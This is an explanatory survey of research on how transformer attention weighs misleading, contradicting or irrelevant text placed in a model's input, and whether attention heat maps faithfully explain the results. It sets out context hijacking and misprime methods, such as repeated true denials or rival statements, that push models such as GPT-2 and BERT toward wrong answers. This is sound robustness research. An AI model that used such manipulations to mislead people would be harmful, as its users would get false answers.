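# Misleading text in a transformer's input, and whether attention weights explain what the model does with it

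## How attention weighs inserted text, and what a faithful explanation is

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost every current language model. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It uses an operation called attention to combine information from different places in the text. For each token, attention assigns weights that sum to 1 across the tokens available to it, then combines their content in proportion to those weights.

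A language model's input usually includes more than a question, such as search results, the output of software tools, earlier conversation and whole documents, and some of this text is irrelevant or false. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The correct next word after "The capital of Germany is" is Berlin. When the sentence "The capital of Germany is Munich." comes first, the model's raw score for Berlin drops by 2.6. If the scores of all other words stayed the same, that drop would divide the odds of Berlin by about 13.

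Cases like this raise two questions. Can the weighting give misleading or irrelevant text so little weight that it makes no difference? And do the weights accurately show what the model relied on? The second question matters in practice because anyone with access to a model's internals can print the weights as a heat map over the text, and a map with "Munich" in dark red looks like an explanation of the error whether or not it is one.

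### From tokens to a weighted sum

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and later language models keep its main parts. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original design). A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately.

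Each part adds its output to the token's existing vector instead of overwriting it. At any layer, a token's vector is therefore the sum of its starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. A plainer name is "running representation". After the last layer, the model converts the final token's running representation into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

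The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, eight per layer in the original design. For each token a head computes three short vectors from the running representation: a query, a key and a value. The query of the receiving token and the key of a candidate token determine how well the two match. The value is the content that the head will carry across. The matching score of candidate *j* is the dot product of the query with that candidate's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length to keep the numbers moderate. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

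$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights that one token gives out within one head sum to 1. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a last matrix, W:

$$\text{write} = W\,(a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_n v_n)$$

An attention head's output is the vector it adds to the receiving token's running representation. Elhage and colleagues stress that this computation has two separable halves. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head reads from, and the value vectors and output matrix determine what it moves from those tokens. An attention weight comes only from the first half, so a weight of 0.4 doesn't show how long the value vector was or whether its content pushed the model toward the right answer or away from it.

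A token can also influence the output through other tokens, even if the last token never attends to it. For example, a word of the question may attend to the inserted sentence in layer 3, and the last token may attend to that word in layer 10. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on how sensitive one token's final representation is to a small change in another token. The bound is a constant times a sum over all routes between the two tokens, where each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it. It leaves out the effect of the change on the weights themselves. A heat map of one head in one layer shows only one step of such a route.

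### Tiny weights, but no zeros

Softmax gives a positive weight to every token that a head can attend to, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. A head can make the weight of an irrelevant sentence tiny, but the weight reaches zero only if it is so small that the computer rounds it off.

Attention weights of exactly zero in a transformer come from a mask and don't reflect relevance. Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero, so that no token can attend to those after it. The position of inserted text therefore matters. A sentence before a question can change the representation of every word in the question, because those words can attend to it. A sentence after a piece of evidence can't change the evidence's representation and can only compete with it for attention from later tokens. In knockout experiments, researchers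 block chosen connections in the same way, by setting their scores to minus infinity.

The attention scores determine how much weight competing tokens take from the evidence. Suppose one head attends from the last token of a question. The token that holds the evidence scores 6, and each of 1,000 filler tokens scores −2. The exponential of 6 is about 403.4 and that of −2 is about 0.135, so the filler adds up to about 135.3 and the evidence gets 403.4 / (403.4 + 135.3), or about 0.75, of the attention weight. Each filler token gets about 0.00025. The table varies the surrounding tokens and holds the scores fixed.

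| Text around the evidence | Sum of competing exponentials | Evidence's share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 filler tokens | 135.3 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 filler tokens | 270.7 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 filler tokens and one rival scoring 6 | 538.8 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 filler tokens and two rivals scoring 6 | 942.2 | 0.30 |

One rival takes as much attention weight as 2,981 filler tokens would, and all of that weight, 0.43, goes to one specific wrong answer. A thousand filler tokens instead split a quarter of the attention weight among unrelated contents, which may largely cancel out. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) starts from the same formula and reports that, in five small open models, measured attention on the evidence falls when rival statements surround it.

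Enough filler can still draw most of the weight away from the evidence. With a million filler tokens, the evidence in the example would keep about 0.003. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every item's weight must shrink in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of items *n* grows. A model can postpone this by widening the gap between scores. To keep a weight of 0.75 among a million filler tokens, the evidence would need a score of 12.9 instead of 6. The required gap grows only with the logarithm of the amount of filler, which is one reason long harmless inputs need not cause serious problems. In a real model, added text can also change the running representations and therefore the scores, which the table holds constant.

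### The attention sink

Because the weights must sum to 1, a head must always attend to something. When no token in the text is a good match, most heads in trained models place their weight on the first token, a pattern called the attention sink. The first token is commonly a marker for the start of the text and has no meaning of its own. Barbero and colleagues found that this marker received almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta.

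They also examined one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a smaller model from Google, to see what the weight does there. The head attends sharply to an apostrophe when the previous token is one, and to the start marker otherwise. Of the value vectors they compared, the marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest. A large weight on a very short vector produces an output close to zero, so attending to the sink effectively turns the head off. The darkest spot on an attention heat map can therefore be a token from which the head takes almost no content.

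Sinks also bear on the first question. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep token representations from blending into one another in deep models, so a local disturbance spreads less. They changed one word in a sentence given to Gemma 7B ("greatest" became "best") and followed the effect through the layers, with and without the start marker. The change affected the other tokens far more without the marker. This gives some support to the idea that sinks dampen the effect of a stray word, but the test is modest. The new word was nearly a synonym of the old one, and removing a marker that the model had in training may disrupt it for other reasons.

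Attention sinks are common, but a transformer can work without them. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a gate after the weighted sum, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that can shrink a head's output. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a gated model, the attention weights have to be read together with the gate, because a head may give a token half its attention and then multiply the result by almost zero.

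Some recent models depart further from standard softmax attention. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In 69 of its 93 layers, a fixed-size memory replaces softmax attention, so those layers have no list of weights summing to 1. The other 24 use gated attention, and a learned weighting of earlier outputs replaces the plain running sum. In the paper's own experiments, on models of only about a million parameters, gating did not reproduce the effect found at scale, and changing the training objective alone removed almost all of the sink. Nearly all the research on inserted text still studies softmax heads, and its conclusions apply only partly to such hybrids.

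### Kinds of inserted text

Added text can help or harm, depending on how it relates to the question. Kukreja and colleagues sort such text into five classes and illustrate each with the query about Germany. They call helpful text "golden" and contradicting text "counterfactual".

| Kind | Text placed before "The capital of Germany is" | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
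| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Contradicting | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 |

The sentence about France raises the score of Berlin even though it names a wrong capital, apparently because it works as a demonstration of the task. The longer sentence about computers offers no alternative answer, yet it lowers the score nearly as much as the outright falsehood does. These figures are for one query and would shift with another. They do show that "distractor", a common word for inserted text that doesn't help, covers cases that may work by different mechanisms.

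Studies also use different names for these kinds of text. In Liu's retrieval task, a prompt contains the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821." and ends by asking for the river's code. A sentence that gives the river another number is a rival statement. A sentence that gives some other noun a code shares only the format. That would make it "related" in the classification above, but here it acts as a mild competitor, not a demonstration. Neutral filler consists of random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. The model has to find the answer in the prompt, whereas Berlin comes from what the model learned in training. Nothing in the text marks one code as true and the other as false, so the experimenter chooses which answer counts as correct, and therefore which sentence counts as "misleading".

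Other studies damage existing text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted words, replaced them with function words such as "the", or scrambled their letters, and compared these changes with interleaving irrelevant sentences.

### Graceful degradation and its measures

A system degrades gracefully if its performance falls slowly and in proportion to the amount of misleading text. There is some mathematical reason to expect this of attention. In *On the Regularity of Attention*, Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021) proved that attention is Lipschitz continuous under certain conditions, chiefly that the vectors stay within a bounded region. Lipschitz continuity means that the change in the output is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Ordinary dot-product attention does not have this property if the vectors are unbounded.

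The theorem gives only a weak guarantee, because the fixed multiple can be very large. In the worked example, a single rival among more than a thousand tokens took 0.32 of the total attention weight away from the evidence, which is consistent with the theorem. The smoothness that protects a model against stray words may also make it miss words that reverse a sentence's meaning. Vuckovic and colleagues point to an earlier finding that a language model completed both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog". They hypothesize that one small word changes the representations too little for the model to tell the sentences apart.

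Experimenters measure degradation in three main ways, which can give different results. The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. In *NanoKnow* (2026), the open model nanochat received the document containing the answer along with distractor documents. When the answer was furthest from the question, accuracy fell gently, from 0.447 with one distractor to 0.378 with four. Garg and Beck tested five models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, altering 10 to 100% of the prompt text eligible for corruption while protecting the answer. Accuracy fell steadily as they altered more of the text. Deleting and replacing words reduced accuracy the most, and adding irrelevant sentences reduced it the least.

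A smooth accuracy curve is weak evidence about how individual answers change. If each answer flips abruptly at its own breaking point, and those points are spread out, average accuracy still declines gradually.

Log-probability is a finer measure than accuracy. Liu divides the probability of the correct answer in a short, clean prompt by its probability in the altered prompt and takes the logarithm. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 gives a loss of 0.41, while accuracy does not change because the correct answer is still the most likely one. The measure can also reveal a threshold. On one of the models, the loss stayed near zero until attention on the evidence fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply, so the degradation was not graceful, whatever the shape of the accuracy curve.

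The third measure is how much text it takes to flip an answer. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) followed a question with one assertion, repeated up to 1,000 times. Some answers flipped almost at once, some flipped only after many repetitions, and others never flipped. The researchers explain this with a proof that, as the assertion is repeated, the representation from which the model predicts approaches a limit. The proof assumes, among other things, an unlimited input length and a common method of encoding positions. If the asserted answer's logit is still lower than the original answer's at the limit, no amount of repetition will flip the answer.

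The softmax formula helps explain this. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so a thousand copies of a sentence can move the average toward that sentence's content but not beyond it. The running representation also still contains what the question and the feed-forward networks added. Hu and colleagues estimated the limit for six models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and used its sign to predict whether an answer would change. Averaged over the models, these predictions were right in roughly 80 to 86% of cases. For some questions, then, no number of copies is enough to change the model's answer.

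### Faithful and plausible explanations

Deciding whether attention weights explain what a model does with misleading text requires a standard for what counts as a truthful account of a prediction. The usual standard comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be either one without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason that sounds sensible but played no part in the forecast.

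They argue that human approval therefore cannot test faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking highlights coincide with correct answers, but every highlight would be false as an explanation of the model. Checking a heat map against the words a human would have marked also fails to test faithfulness, because an explanation of a wrong prediction ought to show the bad reason behind it.

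With human judgement excluded, researchers use indirect tests, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be similar too. The third, which heat maps depend on, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently.

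None of the three assumptions is reliable. Two programs can sort a list identically by different procedures, which counts against the first. The independence assumption fails when a fact appears twice in the input, because either copy may be enough. Jacovi and Goldberg present all three as assumptions the field relies on in practice, and they expressly decline to endorse the third.

The third assumption at least leads to concrete experiments, known as erasure tests. One test measures comprehensiveness by removing the parts of the text that the explanation ranks highest and recording how much the prediction changes. The other measures sufficiency by keeping only those parts and recording how close the prediction stays to the original. If a map puts most of its weight on the sentence about Munich, removing that sentence should change the answer back to Berlin.

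Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation simplifies, so critics can always find an input on which it fails, and we learn little from collecting such counterexamples. Jacovi and Goldberg propose instead to grade how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For attention, it is then more useful to ask which heads and which kinds of text the weights can be trusted for, and how far, than to ask whether the weights are faithful.

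### Correlation, intervention and deletion

Claims about attention and misleading text rest on three kinds of evidence. The weakest is correlation: attention to the evidence in the input is low in trials where the model fails. Liu has a large body of such data and describes it as "predictive, not causal", because the study measured attention without altering it. A rival statement could draw attention away from the evidence and also make the model favor the statement's answer through another mechanism. Attention and accuracy would then fall together, but restoring attention to the evidence might do little to improve accuracy.

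The next step is to change the attention weights and watch the output. If the answer changes, the altered connections matter, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the information may travel by another route. Kukreja and colleagues blocked a broad group of middle-layer heads at the last position from reading an irrelevant sentence, which raised the logit of the correct answer by at most 0.17. When they let the heads read the sentence but replaced their outputs with those from a run without it, they recovered 41 to 90% of the loss the sentence had caused. Most of the sentence's effect on these heads must therefore have reached them indirectly, for example through earlier layers or the words of the question.

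Deleting the inserted text from the prompt is the third kind. It captures the text's effect by every route, so it is the right check on whether the model was misled, but it doesn't show which route the effect took. It can also reveal errors in a heat map. If a sentence receives little attention but removing it changes the answer, the heat map understates that sentence's influence.

Activation patching lies between these last two. Garg and Beck ran models on damaged prompts and, at selected positions and layers, replaced the internal state with the one from the undamaged prompt. In the first layer of a small ten-layer model that they trained on number sequences, a replacement at a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of one at an intact position. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacements at intact positions had more effect. The same shift occurred in the pretrained language models,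 at depths that varied with the task. An attention map from a late layer can therefore show little weight on a damaged word whose influence has already moved into its neighbours.

Interventions can also mislead, because they can put a model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Liu hid neutral filler from attention but left gaps in the position numbering, and retrieval became much worse than when the same filler was visible. The method of hiding the filler caused the damage, but a careless reader could blame the filler itself, which was harmless.

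## True but misleading sentences placed before a question

A model that moved toward the false sentence about Munich was at least following its input. True sentences can mislead a model too. GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". When two copies of "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball." come first, the smallest version answers "basketball", even though the added sentence is compatible with tennis and rules out basketball. Researchers call this effect context hijacking.

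### More layers, more repetitions

In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared versions of GPT-2 with different numbers of layers. On the Nadal example, the 12-layer model switched its answer to basketball after 2 copies of the sentence, the 24-layer model after 8 and the 36-layer model after 11. They then built four larger tasks with 300 to 700 items each, mostly from CounterFact, a collection of facts paired with false alternatives.

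| Task | Sentence placed first, once or more | Text to complete |
|---|---|---|
| Language | [Person] did not speak [wrong language]. | The native language of [person] is |
| Country | [Person] does not live in [wrong country]. | [Person] has a citizenship from |
| Sport | [Person] is not good at playing [wrong sport]. | [Person]'s best sport is |
| City | [Landmark] is not in [wrong city]. | [Landmark] is in the city of |

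For each item, they recorded the smallest number of copies that changed the model's answer, then averaged these numbers for each model and task. This comparison also included the 48-layer version. On average, deeper models needed more copies.

The averages leave out every item whose answer had not changed by the time the prompt reached the model's maximum length. A model was most robust on those items, so each average understates its robustness, and the averages for different models cover different items. The four versions of GPT-2 range from 117 million to about 1.6 billion parameters, and the larger ones have wider layers as well as more of them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of size. Li and colleagues require every added sentence to be true, which is easy to ensure for sentences about a landmark's city but harder for sentences about the languages a person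 did not speak.

### The prompt as a small training set

Li and colleagues explain the depth effect with a simplified model of in-context learning, which is when a trained network adapts to examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Each input in their artificial task is a list of *d* numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A hidden rule, a direction in *d*-dimensional space, determines the label. The rule varies from prompt to prompt but stays near an average direction. A training prompt contains *n* correctly labelled examples and one unlabelled query. The network can memorize the average rule, which stands in for stored knowledge such as Nadal's sport, and use the examples to adjust it.

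A hijacked prompt contains *N* copies of a single example instead. Li and colleagues make this example by moving the query to the nearest point on the decision boundary, the surface where the correct label changes, and giving that point the opposite label to the query's. A point slightly beyond the boundary has that label, so the example counts as true, or as the limiting case of a true example. It is also as similar to the query as an example with that label can be.

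The network in the proof uses linear attention, which multiplies queries and keys but skips the softmax. Li and colleagues prove that such a network with *L* layers can reproduce *L* steps of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, with each layer making one small correction to reduce the error. They then find the starting point and step size that give the lowest error on ordinary training prompts. The best starting point is the memorized average rule, and the best step size is roughly proportional to 1/(*nL*), so a deeper network takes more steps of smaller size.

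On a hijacked prompt, gradient descent pulls the prediction from memory toward the wrong label. Each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between the network's output on the copied example and that wrong label. If we set the constants that the theorem leaves open to 1, the share of the gap that remains after all *L* layers is

$$\left(1-\frac{Nd}{nL}\right)^{L}$$

A larger share means that the network stays closer to what it memorized. The share falls as *N*, the number of hijacking copies, rises, and it grows with *n*, the number of examples in a training prompt, and *L*, the number of layers. Each correction is proportional to the remaining gap, so several small corrections move the prediction less than one large correction of the same total size. If *Nd*/*n* is 0.5, one layer leaves 0.50 of the gap, two layers leave 0.56 and four leave 0.59.

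The formula predicts the right direction for the depth effect but almost no difference between the actual sizes of GPT-2. The share is 0.600 at 12 layers and 0.605 at 48, and it would rise only to 0.61 with unlimited layers. In the Nadal example, however, the number of copies rose from 2 to 11 between 12 and 36 layers. The unknown constants could change the predicted shares, but a gap that large probably has another cause, such as the larger models' better knowledge of the facts or better handling of negation.

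### What the linear model omits

The theory's most important omission is softmax. In linear attention, scores can be negative and need not sum to 1, so ten copies of an example have ten times the effect of one. Softmax makes the copies share a fixed total, which helps explain why Hu and colleagues found that some answers never flip. Li and colleagues dropped those items from their averages. Linear attention also has no attention weights in the usual sense, so the theory doesn't bear directly on whether a heat map would reveal the hijacking.

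The simplified network has one head per layer and no feed-forward networks. To test whether the result holds in a more realistic design, Li and colleagues trained standard transformers with GPT-2's architecture, including softmax, on the same artificial task. Deeper networks were again more robust, which supports the depth effect but doesn't show that the standard networks carry out gradient descent. The linear-transformer tests also fall outside the range where the proof is most secure. The theorem assumes that *n* is at least on the order of *d*², which would be 400 for the 20-number inputs in those tests, but the training prompts contained only 10 to 40 examples.

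The theory also doesn't explain why a language model would treat "not good at basketball" as an example of the answer "basketball". In the artificial task, the hijacking example has the wrong answer as its label, but the sentence in the Nadal prompt mentions basketball only to deny it. The theory assumes that the network already treats the denial as an example of that answer.

### Words as cues to a memory

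In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier, more direct explanation of this. They named context hijacking and compared language models to an associative memory, a system that retrieves a stored item from partial cues. On this view, "Chicago" is a cue for Chicago whether or not the sentence around it contains "not".

One statement that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago was enough to make GPT-2 and Gemma 2B place the tower there. LLaMA-2 7B needed eight copies. A version of Gemma 2B trained to follow instructions could partly handle "not", but it failed when the prompt added that the Chicago river is in Chicago. Jiang and colleagues then used all 21,919 items in CounterFact. They put an instruction such as "Do not think of Guam." before each question, up to five times, and counted how often the wrong answer became more probable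 than the right one. The count rose with the first copy and rose further with more. This test is easier to fail than Li and colleagues' test, because the model's actual answer may still be a third word.

Two variations help distinguish possible causes. When the instruction named the correct answer, as in "Do not think of Paris.", the models became more likely to answer correctly, although following the instruction would have made them less likely to do so. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the name of a language with that of a country, using "France" instead of "French", and the effect persisted. Copying words from the prompt can't fully explain this, because the word that became more likely was not in the prompt.

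To make the memory idea precise, Jiang and colleagues define a task in which each word corresponds to a string of *m* binary features, such as being French or being a capital. Two words are neighbours if their strings differ in one feature. The prompt contains words that tend to be close to a hidden target, and the network has to name the target. They prove that a one-layer transformer can do this almost perfectly if the prompt is long enough. In their construction, attention gives every word in the prompt the same weight, and the value matrix, which produces the value vectors, links each word to its neighbours. The score for a candidate answer is the share of words in the prompt that are its neighbours.

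If six of ten words are neighbours of Paris and the other four are neighbours of Chicago, Paris scores 0.6 and Chicago scores 0.4, so the answer is Paris. Adding three more neighbours of Chicago changes the scores to 0.46 and 0.54, and the answer becomes Chicago. Both denials and assertions add such words.

The construction also shows how little an attention map can reveal. The attention weights are uniform for every prompt, yet the answer depends entirely on which words the prompt contains. All the selectivity comes from the value matrix, which an attention heat map doesn't show.

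Trained networks partly resembled the construction. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the trained value matrix with the one from their proof, accuracy did not fall significantly. But in a variant of the task where relevant words came from one of two clusters, the trained attention was not flat and favoured words in the correct cluster. Attention can therefore filter out unrelated words in this setting, but it would do little to filter out a denial about the Eiffel Tower, because the denial is on the same topic as the question.

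The account covers a single layer and ignores word order, so it can't explain the effect of depth or how a model might learn to use "not". It explains the two variations better than the gradient-descent theory does, since both follow from treating the prompt as a collection of cues.

### Misprimed questions in earlier models

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found a similar failure in BERT, a Google model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. BERT completed "Birds can ..." with "fly", but with "talk" when the word "Talk?" came first. Kassner and Schütze called such a word, which asserts nothing, a misprime, after the priming experiments of psychology.

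The test used only questions that the large version of BERT had answered correctly, and varied the misprime, the misleading text placed before each question. In the largest group, which had 7,034 facts, a random word lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. A wrong answer that the model had ranked highly lowered it by 60 points, and by 41 when 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know." separated it from the question. For 386 questions about birthplaces, the corresponding drops were 12, 99.5 and 98 points. The last two figures come from misprimes chosen to exploit the model's uncertainty, so they are closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary text.

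In *Sorting through the noise*, Pandia and Ettinger (2021) used facts about invented people, so that the models had to take part of the answer from the prompt. A typical item states that Sebastian lives in France and asks for the capital of his country. The researchers added up to three distractors, for example that Rowan lives in Indonesia, and tested BERT, its successor RoBERTa and GPT-2 on 40,928 items. The first related distractor caused a steep drop in accuracy. Further ones had comparatively little effect, and a few models improved. Unrelated distractors, for example that Rowan drives a car, lowered the probability of the right answer gradually as more were added.

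The early ceiling seems to conflict with the Nadal example, where the 36-layer model held out for ten copies. The difference may arise because distractors about Indonesia and Chile support different wrong answers, while every copy of the basketball sentence supports the same one. The steep first drop disappeared in every model except the smallest GPT-2 when the distractor came before the person in question and that person's country. Larger models within a family mostly lost less accuracy, in line with the later depth result, but even the most robust model, the large RoBERTa, lost some.

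### Larger and newer models

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested a model with more than 7 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues suspected that larger models have the same weakness but are harder to exploit. They pointed to an example from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which GPT-4 was asked for the surname of a singer called Elvis whose father was an actor and answered "Presley" instead of "Perkins". That example involves misleading associations, but no denial or repetition.

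Later work has measured a related but broader effect, which is how much a sentence in the prompt raises the probability of its own words. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. One condition places a true, related statement before the question, such as a statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris before a question about Germany's capital. In the smallest model, this raised the logit of the misleading word by 7.06 and that of the right answer by only 1.35. In the largest, the increases were 3.90 and 3.34, so the statement gave the misleading word almost no net advantage. The boost for unrelated single words instead grew with model size, from 0.82 to 1.97. In a second model family, larger models were also better at handling misleading statements but worse at ignoring unrelated words.

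Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models from seven families, including Qwen3 up to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 up to 27 billion. They measured how much more probable a whole sentence becomes as a response once the prompt contains it. This effect was also smaller in larger models, and 2 to 4% of attention heads controlled it. But the sentence's influence on other possible responses increased with model size, so a misleading sentence may still change a larger model's answer even if the model is less likely to repeat it.

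*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that models told to avoid a concept can become more likely to name it, especially when related distracting text follows the instruction. About 27% of attention heads contributed to this rebound and 30% counteracted it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a forbidden concept was much easier to recover from internal representations than an absent one, but harder than one the prompt simply mentioned. The prohibition therefore partly suppressed the concept in those representations without erasing it.

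This evidence doesn't show how often repeated true denials mislead the strongest models of late 2026, which are much larger and commonly reason in writing before they answer. Liu and Chu switched off reasoning mode in Qwen3, so their results can't show whether reasoning would help. The trend with size suggests that simple hijacking should become rarer as models grow, but it doesn't show at what size hijacking would stop.

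### Coherence illusions and the spread of attention

The closest test of how recent models handle a denial comes from psycholinguistics. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models short Dutch stories written for experiments on human readers. In one, Megan eats a pear but not an apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The story is incoherent because she had not eaten an apple before. Readers can miss this when the apple has already been mentioned, a mistake known as a coherence illusion.

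The researchers measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, so each extra bit means half the probability. The table gives the average surprisal of "an apple" after "again" for two Dutch models, GEITje (7 billion parameters) and a GPT-Neo (125 million parameters).

| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | GEITje, bits | GPT-Neo, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a yellow apple | a green apple | 3.6 | 5.6 |
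| a yellow apple | a green pear | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| a yellow pear | a green apple | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| a yellow pear | a green pear | 17.4 | 13.3 |

The last two rows are both incoherent, but denying that Megan ate an apple still lowered GEITje's surprisal by almost 9 bits, making the phrase more than 400 times as likely. The order of conditions was the same for the multilingual models, including Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

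The middle rows show that negation still had some effect. The apple's surprisal under GEITje was 3.9 bits lower when Megan had eaten one than when the story denied it, while the difference for the small GPT-Neo was only 0.9 bits. A model that only combined cues would not produce such a gap, at least not without using word order. Surprisal also predicted how long human readers looked at the critical words, so a denied word makes later text easier for people to process too, even if it would rarely lead them to a wrong answer about the Eiffel Tower.

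Takmaz and colleagues then tested whether the misleading mention changes attention. For each head, they computed the entropy of the weights that "again" gives to earlier words. Entropy is zero if one word receives all the weight and 4 bits if 16 words share it equally. They compared the two incoherent versions, with and without the earlier apple. In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, the heads whose entropy differed were mostly in the later half of the layers. In the larger EuroLLM, the strongest differences were in the middle layers. Some heads spread their attention more widely when the misleading word was present and others concentrated it, so neither a rise nor a fall in entropy could serve as a general warning sign of misleading context.

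A more basic limit of the measure is that it doesn't show which word a head attends to. A head that puts all its weight on the apple has the same entropy as one that puts it all on the pear. Takmaz and colleagues also caution that widely spread attention doesn't necessarily mean confusion, because a head may have to gather information from many words.

To test whether the heads mattered, Takmaz and colleagues took the 25 heads with the largest entropy differences in the medium GPT-2 and set their value vectors to zero, leaving the attention weights unchanged. Surprisal stayed the same in the version that never mentioned an apple beforehand and changed in the other three. The selected heads therefore seem to carry information about earlier mentions, including those that make the story coherent. The paper reports no comparison with 25 randomly chosen heads, so it is unclear how much the selection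 by entropy contributed. In similar stories with "too" instead of "again", zeroing the same heads' value vectors changed surprisal in all four versions.

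## Contradicting statements compared with neutral filler in long inputs

Most of the misleading sentences discussed so far appeared in short prompts, close to the question. Current models accept inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and their answers tend to get worse as the input grows. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) documented this decline in 18 models in *Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma whose title became the common name for the problem. They attributed the decline to input length and kept their tasks simple to isolate its effect.

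But a longer input usually also contains more statements that resemble the evidence, and the softmax formula suggests that these should do far more damage than neutral text. In the worked example, one rival received as much attention as 2,981 filler tokens. Liu tested whether trained models behave this way.

### The river's code among filler and rivals

Liu puts the evidence, the sentence that gives the river's code as 4821, at a random position in each prompt and asks for the code at the end of the prompt. Each prompt has four versions. Three have the same length and the evidence at the same position, and the fourth is shorter.

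| Version | Text around the evidence |
|---|---|
| Short | None |
| Neutral | Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence |
| Competing | Sentences of the same form, each giving a code to one of 51 nouns |
| Masked | Neutral filler that the model can't attend to, although the position numbers still count it |

The nouns in the competing version are random, so some of its sentences are rival statements about the river and the rest share only the format. On average, a prompt contains 0.8 rival statements at 512 tokens, 3.2 at 2,048 tokens and about 50 at 32,768 tokens.

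Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. Four of the five models stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 at up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed in that range up to 32,000. The fifth, OLMo-2-1B, still answered 91% of the questions correctly at 2,048 tokens. Competing statements cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, its median loss, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the right answer's probability falls relative to the short prompt, was 0.004 with neutral numbers and 4.76 with competing statements. A loss of 4.76 means that the right answer became about 117 times less probable.

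The rivals caused almost all of this damage. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.02 to 0.34 without a rival, depending on the model, and 1.38 to 3.24 with at least one. The loss was therefore 9 to 110 times as high with rivals. In the abstract, Liu attributes the increase to a single rival, but these averages include prompts with several. With exactly one rival in a 2,048-token prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss rose from 0.03 to 1.37, a roughly 45-fold increase. These ratios are large partly because the loss without a rival is close to zero.

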